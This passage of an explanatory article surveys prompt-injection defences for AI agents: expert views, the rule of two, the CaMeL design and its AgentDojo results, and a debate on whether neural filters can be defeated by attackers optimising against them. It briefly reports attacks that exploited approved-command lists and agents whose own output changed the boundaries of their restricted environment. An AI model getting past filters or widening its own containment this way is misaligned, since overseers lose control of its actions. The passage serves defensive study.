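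OpenAI has taken a similar view of the problem but a slightly different view of the remedy. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, the company said that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It described both training against automated attacks and safeguards outside the model.

*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June 2026 and urged companies to restrict what a hijacked agent can do. The developer Simon Willison warns against giving an agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent any two of these without human approval. Fogel considers both rules helpful but incomplete,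 since some attacks work with only two.

CaMeL is a more rigorous version of the same idea. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to find the time of a meeting in an email and send it to a colleague called Anna. The system handles this in four stages:

- A first language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the time, look up Anna's address, send the message.
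- A second model reads the email and extracts the time. It has no access to tools, so instructions hidden in the email have nothing to act on.
- Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
- Before each action, the software checks that record against a security policy. It might allow a message to Anna's address from the user's contacts, for example, but not to an address that appeared in the email.

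An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email. This guarantee holds even if neither model recognises the attack, but it depends on the policies and the software that enforces them.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office, with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", don't fit the design because the plan has to come from the untrusted text. CaMeL also can't ensure that the extracted information is true. If the email gave the wrong time for the meeting, the agent would send that time to Anna.

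### Does a filter inherit the weakness it guards against?

Sceptics object that most of these safeguards are themselves neural networks. If training can't make a classifier robust, they see no reason it should make a purifier or a filter robust. The image results support them. Attackers beat DiffPure by computing accurate gradients through a second network, without exploiting any new kind of weakness. A filter can also introduce a new failure, since an attacker could learn to make it block harmless requests.

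Supporters of filters reply that an attack has to get past both the filter and the model. If the filter misses 5% of attacks and the model fails on 10%, only 0.5% succeed, provided the two failures are unrelated. But an attacker who can optimise against both will look for inputs that defeat them together, and the attack success rate may then be close to that against the stronger layer alone.

The strength of this reply depends mostly on what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient through every layer, so adding another layer mainly adds computing time. Someone attacking a commercial language model sees little more than a refusal and may lose the account after too many attempts. A filter that is weak by the no-errors standard can therefore still be useful for increasing the effort an attack takes. Output filters have a further advantage because the attacker must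 get a long, detailed answer past them, and an answer disguised heavily enough to pass may be useless to the attacker.

The objection applies less to limits on an agent's actions. A model that has no permission to send email can't send it, however cleverly an attacker words the request. But people choose the permissions, and they can choose badly. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because it already contained every command the attack needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the restricted environment that was supposed to contain it. A strict design avoids such gaps by giving the agent less freedom, but every restriction rules out some legitimate work. An image classifier can't be protected this way, because its only action is to give a label, and a wrong label is the failure.
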